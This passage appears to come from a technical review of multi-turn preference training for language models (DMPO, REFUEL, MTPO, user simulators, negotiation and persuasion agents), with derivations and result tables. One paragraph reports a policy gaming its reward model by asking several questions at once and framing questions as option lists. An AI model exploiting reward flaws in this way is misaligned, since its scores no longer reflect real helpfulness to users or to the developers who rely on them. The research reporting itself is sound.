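The formula for d* wrongly assumes that we can choose any occupancy measure. Suppose two openings earn no reward themselves, but the first leads to a high reward at the second turn. The formula would leave both openings as common as before, while making second turns that follow the first opening more common. That is impossible because each second turn follows exactly one opening. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and describe DMPO as a good approximation.

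The DMPO loss is still exact in one case, when each state contains the whole history, each message determines its reply, and all transcripts have the same length. The first condition makes the occupancy penalty equal to the ordinary penalty at every turn multiplied by φ(t, T). When the other two also hold, the values cancel from turn to turn as they do for tokens. DMPO then has the same optimum as RLHF with this weighted penalty and a normalised reward. The penalty is heavier on early messages than in standard RLHF, so DMPO matches standard RLHF exactly only when there is a single turn.

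Random replies still break the equivalence, because the luck terms are separate from the partition function. In the joke example, the only real choice is the opening, where φ is always 1, so DMPO fits the same gap of +0.87 as DPO when given the same labels.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues tested DMPO on three text simulators: an online shop, elementary science experiments and household tasks. The preferred transcripts came from experts and the rejected ones from a fine-tuned model. The rejected transcripts included repetitive or meaningless actions. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

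| Task | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.006, and Llama's score on familiar household tasks fell by 0.041. With the meaningless transcripts removed, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for a method that repeatedly explores and retrains with the DPO loss.

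The gains may come from the length normalisation. DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected transcripts grew longer, while DMPO's held up. The experiments did not vary how random the environment was, so they provide no evidence about luck terms.

### Repair 2: a different account of what raters judge

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) keeps the policy's log probabilities as the score but assumes that the labels reflect regret, meaning how much worse each choice was than acting optimally, instead of the reward collected. For example, if two robots are rewarded only for reaching a goal and neither reaches it, both earn nothing, but most people would prefer the one that moved towards the goal over the one that moved away.

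The regret of a message is V_h(s_h) − Q_h(s_h, a_h). Its negative, the advantage, is exactly the optimal policy's implicit reward at that turn. For two pieces of behaviour, labelled + and −, contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore assumes

P(+ preferred to −) = σ( Σ₊ γᵗ α log π*(a_t | s_t) − Σ₋ γᵗ α log π*(a_t | s_t) )

where α sets the strength of a bonus for randomness and has the role of β. Hejna and colleagues note that the method extends easily to a penalty relative to a reference policy, in which case log(π*/π_ref) replaces log π*. No partition function or luck term appears, so the two pieces of behaviour can even start from different states. Given unlimited labels that follow the regret model, they prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the rater's true reward. DPO is the special case in which each piece of behaviour is one action and both start from the same state.

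In the example, a rater who judges by regret knows that the joke is worth −0.4 on average, so she prefers A to B 40% of the time, whether or not this user laughed. DPO trained on these labels fits a gap of −0.4, which is the RLHF optimum. With γ = 1 and a reference policy, CPL's loss is the same as DPO's on whole transcripts, so the way people label restores the equivalence, rather than a different loss.

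This is demanding for raters, who have to ignore how the conversation turned out and judge each message by how it would have turned out on average, given optimal behaviour afterwards. Lang and colleagues take the opposite view, that people can't judge a message well until they see its consequences, and so argue for showing raters whole transcripts. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats the criticism that reward-based models describe human preferences poorly. But regret could fit people's judgements of a robot's movements better than their judgements of a conversation that ended in an insult.

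The main experiments cannot settle this, because Hejna and colleagues computed the labels from an expert policy's value estimates. The labels therefore followed the regret model by construction. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, they compared CPL with a method that first learns a reward and then uses offline reinforcement learning. With the robot's state as input and few comparisons, CPL did better on five tasks. With camera images and few comparisons, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast on images and needed less than a quarter as many parameters.

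Hejna and colleagues also used real human labels for simulated walking and hopping robots, with only 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. They compared their method with Preference Transformer, which learns a reward model before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | CPL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 109.2 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 48.3 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 109.1 | 86.7 |
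| Hopper, replay data | 72.4 | 78.9 |

CPL clearly won on one dataset and lost on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels in the second dataset did not follow the regret model because one person produced them all using rules planned in advance. If so, CPL's performance depends on how raters approach their task.

### Repair 3: an environment without luck

Xiong and colleagues instead restrict the task to solving mathematics problems with Python. The model writes code, reads the interpreter's output and continues, for up to six rounds. The same code normally gives the same output, so the value after the output equals the value expected before it, and every luck term is zero. Their multi-turn DPO loss adds up the log ratios of the model's own messages and leaves out the tool's output. When the tool is deterministic, the original proof applies to the whole transcript, provided its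 other premises hold.

Leaving out the tool's output matters in practice because ordinary DPO treats this output as text the model wrote, so training also changes the probabilities the model gives to error messages and printed numbers. To compare the methods, Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem, paired a correct solution with an incorrect one, and repeated training over several rounds with fresh solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark.

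| Model | Fine-tuned start, GSM8K / MATH | DPO including tool output | Multi-turn DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Multi-turn DPO did better for every model, by about 2 points on average. The best results depended on replacing the reference policy with the latest model after each round. With a fixed reference policy, as in the equivalence proof, Gemma-1.1 reached only 79.9% and 48.0%. The experiment shows that the loss is useful, but it does not test whether the two methods reach the same policy, because it included no model trained by reinforcement learning.

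The restriction is easy to overlook. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes tool outputs and a verifier's decisions as random samples, but derives a DPO loss by applying the formula for a single response to the whole trajectory. That formula assumes training can freely change the probability of every trajectory, including the parts the policy does not write. In the joke example with β = 1, it would give A a probability of 0.86 and have almost every user laugh. The derivation is sound only if a tool always returns the same output for the same input, as a calculator does.

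Xiong and colleagues state that their loss is biased when a human or another model replies in the chat, and they sketch a correction. Developers would train a value network to estimate the value before and after each reply. They would then subtract the resulting luck terms from each transcript's implicit reward inside the loss. In the example, this adds 2.4 points to transcripts in which the joke succeeds and subtracts 9.6 from those in which it offends. The DPO loss is then lowest at a gap of −0.4, the RLHF optimum.

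They left this correction for later work and noted that it makes the distinction between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning less clear. The value network has to predict how users will reply and how much the outcomes are worth, so it brings back much of what DPO removed. Xiong and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for random replies also covers a procedure that fits an explicit reward function and a model of the replies, then computes the best policy from both.

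## Multi-turn training methods and their results in dialogue

### Training only the last message

Developers can avoid the problem of user replies by training only on the last message of each recorded conversation. They treat the earlier messages as a long prompt and apply DPO or RLHF as usual. No reply follows the last message, so the equivalence proof still applies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Rafailov and colleagues handled Anthropic's multi-turn dialogue data this way.

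This shortcut has two faults. First, another policy wrote the model's side of the recorded histories. In use, the trained model continues from its own earlier messages, which may be longer or contain different questions or mistakes. This is covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it receives in use. Small deviations add up over a conversation. If each message has a 5% chance of leading somewhere the data do not cover, about 19% of conversations will have done so after four messages.

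The second fault is that the label rewards the next message instead of the whole conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contained a full program based on guesses about what the user wanted, and another asked the user about those details. A judge model rated the program more helpful than the question, although the program was wrong. When the researchers simulated two or three further turns and scored the result, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

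Adding a separate reward model does not necessarily fix the second fault. According to *MUSIC* (2025), the pairs in widely used preference datasets mostly contain a single turn or differ only in the final turn, so a reward model can learn little from them about what makes a whole conversation good. Reward models trained on pairs that differ throughout the conversation agreed better with strong judge models on multi-turn tasks.

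### REFUEL

Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL (short for "regressing the relative future") to correct both faults. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current policy π_t talks with a user up to a randomly chosen turn, which produces a history s.
2. The policy writes two replies to this history, y and y′.
3. The policy and the user finish the two conversations separately.
4. A reward model scores the complete transcripts, giving R and R′.
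5. Training fits a new policy π by minimising

( (1/η) · [ log( π(y|s) / π_t(y|s) ) − log( π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s) ) ] − (R − R′) )²

The number 1/η plays the same role as β. The policy generates its own side of the history, which removes the covariate shift, and the reward depends on how the conversation ends. Restarting a language model from the same history is easy, but a real person cannot continue twice from the same point, so in practice this procedure needs a simulated user.

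The loss comes from the change of variables in DPO, with a Q-value in place of the reward. The partition function cancels because both replies follow the same history. The difference in Q-values is unknown, but R − R′ equals it on average. R − R′ can therefore serve as the target, because a squared loss is minimized by predicting the average of its targets.

REFUEL therefore handles lucky and unlucky replies correctly. In the earlier example, where 80% of users enjoy the joke, the regression targets average −0.4, which is the true gap. If a reward model instead picked the better of two finished conversations and DPO trained on its choices, the joke would win 80% of the time and DPO would fit a gap of +1.39. REFUEL's targets are noisy, however, because each is either 2 or −10, so estimating the average well takes many pairs.

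REFUEL does not need PPO's critic network, but it still needs a reward model to score whole transcripts. Its optimum also differs from that of standard RLHF, because each round measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of a fixed reference. On a single-turn task, a second round, if solved exactly, would have the same effect as halving β, as with self-labelling.

Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy by at most the order of

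H · √(1/T) + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε)

H is the number of turns, and ε is the average squared error of the regression. C_s limits how much more often the comparison policy reaches a given history than the policies in training do, and C_y limits how much more often it writes a given reply to that history. This is a coverage condition like those of Song and colleagues, extended to histories. The first term shrinks slowly with the number of training rounds, so the theorem guarantees little for the main experiment, which ran only two.

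### Results by turn

The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations of up to five turns. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the user, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, provided the scores. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the starting model on 500 test prompts. The baselines included DPO and REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same regression loss as REFUEL. The first row of the table uses recorded replies, and the other rows use new replies from the policy.

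| Method | Source of histories | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, recorded replies | dataset | last | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO | dataset | last | 56.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO | policy | last | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO | dataset | all | 57.4% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
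| REBEL | dataset | last | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | policy | last | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | dataset | all | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, second round | policy | all | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Fully offline DPO on the last turn made the model worse than it was before training from the second turn onwards. The REBEL and REFUEL rows use the same loss, so comparing them shows the effect of each of the two faults separately. Correcting either fault alone raised the average by 2.7 points, and correcting both raised it by about 5. The gains came late in the conversation, and at the first turn REFUEL did worse than several methods that don't account for future turns.

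Gao and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter REFUEL model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in long conversations. The REFUEL model won 57.2% at turn four and 58.6% at turn five, compared with 53.0% and 55.4% for the larger model. This lead is uncertain because, with 500 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The larger model was well ahead in the first two turns and had a higher overall average, at 61.2%.

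The comparison with DPO is incomplete. Gao and colleagues did not train DPO on all turns with histories from the current policy, so the table cannot show whether the squared loss outperforms DPO's loss on the same data. They also left out PPO because of its memory requirements.

In a second experiment, the trained model answered a series of user questions from recorded conversations, so the next question was the same whatever the model said. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data, where people wrote the questions, and 79.6% on UltraInteract, the source of the prompts in the first experiment. The best REBEL variants won 80.2% and 73.4%. This experiment tests whether a model can build on its own earlier answers, but not whether it can ask a useful question and benefit from the reply.

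### Comparing whole conversations without a reward

REFUEL assumes that a single score can rank transcripts. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and introduces Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). MTPO uses a preference model that takes two complete conversations and estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first, so the model can represent circular preferences. Ignoring the KL penalty, MTPO looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium.

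The policy learns by playing against itself. The Q-value of a message is the average probability that the finished conversation beats another conversation by the same policy, minus the KL penalties. The opposing conversation starts from the opening instead of from the same turn, because a good message should also compare well with conversations that would never have reached this point. If α is the weight of the penalty and η the step size, the update is

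π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(αη) · π_t(a|s)^(1−αη) · exp( η Q(s, a) )

The reference policy stays in MTPO's formula, so its influence doesn't fade from round to round as it can in REFUEL. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium when training can set every probability separately. Their practical version for language models needs a value network, so MTPO removes the scalar reward but keeps most of the other components of reinforcement learning.

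MTPO optimises how often a conversation wins, not the average reward, so it would choose the joke in the earlier example, as DPO does.

Shani and colleagues tested the method on Education Dialogue, a set of conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing in advance how the student likes to learn. Gemini wrote the original conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 models on them to play the two roles. Gemini Ultra chose the better conversation in each pair, both to provide training data and to evaluate the results. The table shows how often the first method in each comparison won. The variant tested, MTPO-τ, has the policy play against a mixture of itself and the reference policy.

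| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Multi-turn RLHF used the same optimisation procedure as MTPO but with a learned scalar reward, so the comparison in the last row is a fairly direct test of the scalar reward. However, the evaluation favours MTPO, because the judge picks the better of two conversations and MTPO is trained to win almost exactly that kind of comparison. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, MTPO-τ won only 58.8% of comparisons with multi-turn RLHF. The experiment had no DPO baseline and no human judges.

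One baseline, a hybrid, used single-turn RLHF with forward-looking labels. The researchers branched a conversation at some turn, finished both versions, and labeled the two replies according to which version the judge preferred. Multi-turn RLHF still beat this baseline in 59.2% of comparisons judged by Flan-T5 XL. One explanation Shani and colleagues suggest is that the labels go out of date, because a reply's value depends on how the policy will continue, and training changes the policy.

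### Single-turn training with a Q-value as the reward

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, deal with outdated labels by re-estimating the values after each round of training. Their method, IterPO, collects complete conversations between the current policy and its users, labels every message with the discounted reward that followed, and fits a reward model to these labels by ordinary supervised learning. The reward model estimates Q^π(s, a), the average discounted reward if the policy sends message a after history s and then continues as it does now. IterPO then runs single-turn GRPO with this estimate as the reward, deploys the new policy and collects another batch of conversations.

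The policy improvement theorem, a classical result in reinforcement learning, justifies this. Suppose that after every possible history, the new policy's messages have at least as high an average Q^π as the old policy's. If the new policy writes only the first message and the old policy writes the rest, the average outcome is at least as good as if the old policy had written every message. If the new policy also writes the second message, the average outcome again cannot get worse, and the same argument applies to each later turn. The new policy is therefore at least as good over the whole conversation.

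Single-turn methods can work in a conversation if they use Q^π as the reward for each message. Q^π already averages over the user's possible replies, so the history can serve as the prompt and the message as a complete response. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO, but the equivalence proof for DPO also applies to each turn if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with Q^π as the reward. DPO would then fit the correct gap in the joke example, as it does with labels based on regret. DPO's loss can stay the same, but the labels have to come from a model of how conversations continue, and that model needs refitting as the policy changes.

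The theorem's conditions are hard to meet exactly. The estimate of Q^π contains errors, and GRPO improves the policy on average over sampled histories, not after every history. Jiang and colleagues extend the result to allow for both kinds of error. They also warn that a policy that nearly always sends the same message provides no data on alternatives. Developers could prompt the policy to vary the tone or length of its messages, but the conversations would then come from a different policy, and estimating Q^π from them would require a correction.

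Unlike REFUEL, IterPO does not need a user during training or two continuations of the same conversation, so a company could use logs of real conversations. So far the evidence comes from simulations with another language model as the partner, in which IterPO had the highest returns on five of six negotiation tasks.

### Tests with real users

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM, a multi-turn training method, with people. It scores a reply by simulating the next few turns and rating the resulting conversation for task success, brevity and engagement. The ratings come from fixed metrics and a judge model, so the method doesn't require training a reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user, and applied both DPO and PPO to the same kind of reward.

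| Model | Documents, similarity to target text (BLEU) | Code, % passing tests | Mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Neither PPO nor online DPO is clearly better, and they also started from different checkpoints. Online DPO had more training than offline DPO because it continued from the offline DPO model. DPO can evidently learn useful conversational behaviour with rewards that account for later turns. In a separate comparison on document editing, these rewards worked better than rewards for the immediate reply.

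In the user study, 201 people each wrote a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Compared with the starting model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The study did not include a model trained on single-turn rewards, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from multi-turn rewards rather than from further training. On a separate question-answering test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

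Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and the same judges, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

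| Test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Judges' score with the fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Real people, win rate against the starting assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the judges' score by 20 points in conversations with that same simulator, but real people did not notice an improvement. Training with the fine-tuned user helped in both cases. However, participants chose one reply at a time and the conversation continued from their choice, so the study measured which next message people preferred in a shared conversation, not how well each assistant would have managed a whole conversation alone.

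These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, where training with a role-playing user improved people's ratings. The two studies differed in their starting models, rewards and methods of collecting people's judgements, so it isn't clear why only one found a benefit. Training with a role-playing user can evidently improve people's ratings in some setups, but a higher score in simulation does not establish that it has.

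### How far simulated users limit the evidence

REFUEL was trained and tested with the same simulated user. Suh and colleagues found large gains in this setting that did not carry over to people, so REFUEL's advantage of about 5 points over last-turn training may be larger or smaller with real users. MTPO's evidence has a similar weakness, because language models played the student and judged the lessons.

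Suh and colleagues attribute the problem to role-playing models being too cooperative and predictable. Real users leave out information, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. When both trained assistants were tested with the fine-tuned user, the one trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as the conversation went on. This is another case of covariate shift, caused here by the user's turns. A predictable user also makes the luck terms small, so experiments with role-playing users probably understate the harm of training with DPO on whole transcripts.

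More capable simulators do not reliably solve this. Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from larger role-playing models. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the starting model from 67.9% to 75.0% on a benchmark of real requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that tests with simulators estimate an assistant's performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

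One way to make user simulators more realistic is to train them against a detector. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a simulator on conversations with a mental-health chatbot and trained a second model to tell its messages from those of real users. Zhu and colleagues then used DPO to make the simulator prefer messages that the detector rated as real, and repeated the process. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between failure rates with simulated users and failure rates with real users rose from 0.53 after fine-tuning to 0.82 after two rounds. Fourteen versions are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but human annotators also found the simulated conversations harder to identify. The simulator has not yet been used to train a chatbot.

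Even with a realistic simulated user, the policy could still exploit flaws in the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy in simulated conversations, where the reward was the average of a reward model's scores for the individual replies. The policy learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once and framing questions as lists of options.

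## Negotiation, persuasion and other strategic tasks

In a strategic task, the outcome depends on another party who has their own goals and reacts to what the model says. A hotel manager who gets a call asking for lower prices, for example, may not want the model to succeed, whereas most of the simulated users in the last section did. The reward usually comes late, often only when the conversation ends, and a good early move can look worse than the alternatives at the time.

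### Why a good opening can look bad

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard form of bargaining. The buyer has a highest acceptable price b and the seller a lowest acceptable price s, and neither knows the other's limit. If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Otherwise, both gain nothing.

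Suppose a model sells an item with s = 40. A quarter of buyers would pay up to 100, and the rest up to 60. The model can open at 55, which every buyer accepts, or at 90, which only the first group accepts.

| Seller's strategy | Average gain after the first reply | Average gain at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open at 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Open at 90 and never come down | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Open at 90 and come down to 55 after a refusal | 12.5 | 23.75 |

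Even a rater who sees the buyer's first reply will prefer opening at 55 rather than 90 about three times in four, because three buyers in four refuse to pay 90. DPO on these labels trains the model to open at 55. Over the whole negotiation, however, opening at 90 is better if the model lowers its price later, since the seller can use a refusal to tell which group the buyer belongs to.

Bergemann and colleagues saw this pattern in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded. It had the largest share of the available gains and the highest deal rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. The models differ in many other ways, so the tournament does not prove that their opening offers caused the results.

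### Credit, exploration and a changing partner

The example contains three separate difficulties for a training method.

One problem is credit assignment, or working out which messages earned the final reward. If a buyer refuses 90 and then pays 55, the seller gains 15, the same as if it had opened at 55, so that transcript alone doesn't show that opening at 90 was good. If a buyer pays 90, every message shares the credit, including the small talk. Estimating the value of opening at 90 requires averaging over many conversations.

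Exploration, which means trying moves that the data do not contain, also matters. Opening high and coming down later pay off only when the seller does both. If the sellers in a dataset open at 90 but never come down, opening at 55 looks better. If they always open at 55, the dataset contains no information about opening at 90. New conversations can show that the combination works, but only if the policy sometimes tries both moves in the same negotiation.

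The partner's behaviour can also change. A buyer who would pay 100 gains 10 by accepting 90 and 45 by waiting for 55. Once such buyers learn that the model lowers its price, they refuse 90 too, and the high opening earns only 15. If one buyer in ten walks away after refusing, the high opening earns 13.5 on average, less than opening at 55. The standard description of a conversation assumes that replies to a given history always follow the same distribution. When they don't, the best policy changes with the partner, whichever algorithm is used to find it.

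### DPO for social agents

DPO can handle some of this. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests several versions of DPO on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two language models play characters with private goals, for example in a negotiation or a joint project. GPT-4o scores each character's progress toward its goal from 0 to 10 and the effect on the relationship from −5 to 5.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations by GPT-4-turbo. The resulting agent then talked with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o, and the researchers built preference pairs from its failures:

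1. GPT-4o picked out a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
2. The agent restarted from just before that turn and finished the conversation five times.
3. If the best new conversation scored higher than the original, the two formed a pair.
4. GPT-4o selected the stretch of the better conversation that made the difference, usually three turns long, and the researchers took a stretch of equal length from the original.

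Segment-level DPO (SDPO) applies the DPO loss to the agent's messages in these two stretches. Ordinary DPO used only the first message that differed. ETO and DMPO compared whole conversations and started each new one from the beginning. The table shows goal scores with three partners.

| Agent | With itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.24 | 7.70 | 7.19 |
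| After fine-tuning on expert conversations | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| Then DPO on one message | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| Then ETO on whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| Then DMPO on whole conversations | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 |
| Then SDPO on segments | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 7.90 | 7.90 | 7.47 |

Every form of DPO improved on the fine-tuned agent, and those covering several turns did better than the one covering a single message. Relationship scores mostly rose too, so the agents did not reach their goals by antagonising the other character. Supervised training on the better conversations alone hardly helped, which suggests that contrasting them with the failures matters. The gains were largest when the trained agent played both characters. GPT-4o both helped build the training pairs and graded the results, which may favour SDPO.

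Ma and colleagues argue that the partition function cancels only if the two segments have equal length. Their derivation does not justify the equal weights that SDPO's loss gives to messages. It starts from the occupancy measure that DMPO uses, and the substitution would give the first of three messages three times the weight of the last. The earlier turn-by-turn derivation does produce equal weights, and it does not need segments of equal length. However, the luck terms remain because a character in SOTOPIA can reply in many ways.

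Length did matter in practice. Training collapsed when the rejected segment had three messages and the preferred one had one, and again with five rejected messages and three preferred. It did not collapse when the preferred segment had more messages, though the agents did worse than with equal lengths. A severe form of likelihood displacement could explain this pattern more simply than the partition function. If most of the messages in a pair are rejected ones, the model can lower the loss by making everything it writes less probable.

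The experiment also shows when a fixed set of pairs can be enough. GPT-4o marked 1,202 turns as errors, and the final dataset had 1,019 pairs, so five new attempts from the same point seem to have usually included a better one. The agent could already produce good conversations some of the time, and training had to make them more common. Better conversations from GPT-4-turbo were less useful. Agents trained on them scored 8.11 with themselves, against 8.42 for agents that learned from their own attempts with the same partner. Pairs from conversations with both partners gave better results than pairs from either one alone.

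These pairs were offline only in that the researchers collected them once, before DPO began. The agent had written the preferred messages itself, in live conversation with a partner. A developer who has only recordings of other people's negotiations is in a weaker position.

*Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on the same benchmark. Because the quality of a single utterance is not strictly tied to final success, it converts the score of a whole conversation into separate rewards for each utterance, on several dimensions. It reports a goal score of 8.31 on the full benchmark, between SDPO's scores when paired with itself and with GPT-4o. Scores depend so much on the partner that these figures do not show which method is better.

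### A commercial price negotiation

*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's travel company Fliggy, compares DPO with reinforcement learning on the real task of persuading hotel managers to change their prices. The agent, a Qwen3-32B model trained for this task, contacts the managers. It has to follow a fixed procedure, avoid confusing several related prices and make no promises that the company can't keep.

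Their method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), combines three sources of reward. A reward model trained on preference pairs scores how well a reply matches the style of good human negotiators. A second language model judges persuasion, emotional tone and adherence to the procedure, and simple rules check prices, formatting and forbidden words. The total reward is

R_total = R_model · ( 1 ± E/n )

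where E is the sum of the judge's and the rules' scores, limited to the range from −n to n. The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a positive E always helps. With n = 100 and E = 50, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −1. This keeps the reward model in charge. A broken rule can cancel a positive score but can't make it negative.

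The company's negotiators wrote or corrected many of the 6,632 preference samples in the training data. Three experts agreed on ratings for 30 ordinary conversations and 45 cases that an earlier model had handled badly.

| Method | Rating, 1 to 5 | Conversations with an excellent reply | Bad cases fixed | Fixed without a remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.43 | 13% | – | – |
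| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 93% | 31% |
| DPO | 3.80 | 33% | 93% | 40% |
| PPO | – | – | 87% | 33% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 43% | 71% | 44% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 67% | 93% | 76% |

Zeng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO lowered both the ratings and the share of excellent replies. GRPO did better than DPO on ordinary conversations but fixed only 32 of the 45 bad cases, while DPO fixed 42. Reinforcement learning alone therefore had no consistent advantage. The researchers trained PPO, GRPO and REPO with the same budget and settings, and attribute REPO's lead to its reward.

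DPO did not use the judge or the rules, so we can't tell how much of REPO's advantage over DPO comes from reinforcement learning. The samples are also small, and the gap between DPO and GRPO in excellent replies is three conversations. REPO and GRPO also had no KL penalty, so they did not optimise the objective in the equivalence proof.

Zeng and colleagues then compared REPO with the company's existing dialogue system, which classifies what the hotel wants, in 9,653 real conversations. The share of hotels that responded after the first message rose from 46.7% to 58.9%, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%. They consider this comparable to the performance of human negotiators. The test is good evidence that REPO's agent does better than the older system with real people. It provides no evidence about DPO, because the DPO, PPO and GRPO models did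 not meet the company's launch requirements and were therefore not included.

Success here means a hotel agreed to the company's request. The study did not measure whether the hotels gained from the new prices or later regretted them.

### Rewards from a listener's beliefs

REPO's judge can score individual replies, but it has to estimate their effect on the hotel manager. If the partner is simulated, researchers can measure the effect directly. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a method called PROBE-RPO.

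The researchers use Qwen3-14B to simulate listeners, each with a hidden profile. One profile describes a woman who resists because the proposal threatens her identity, and another describes a man who resists because he dislikes pressure. Repeating an argument makes the listeners more resistant. After each reply, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the listener in the copy three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. They record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and then discard the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation.

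If B_t is the average over the three questions of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the reward for turn t is

( B_t − B_{t−1} ) / 2

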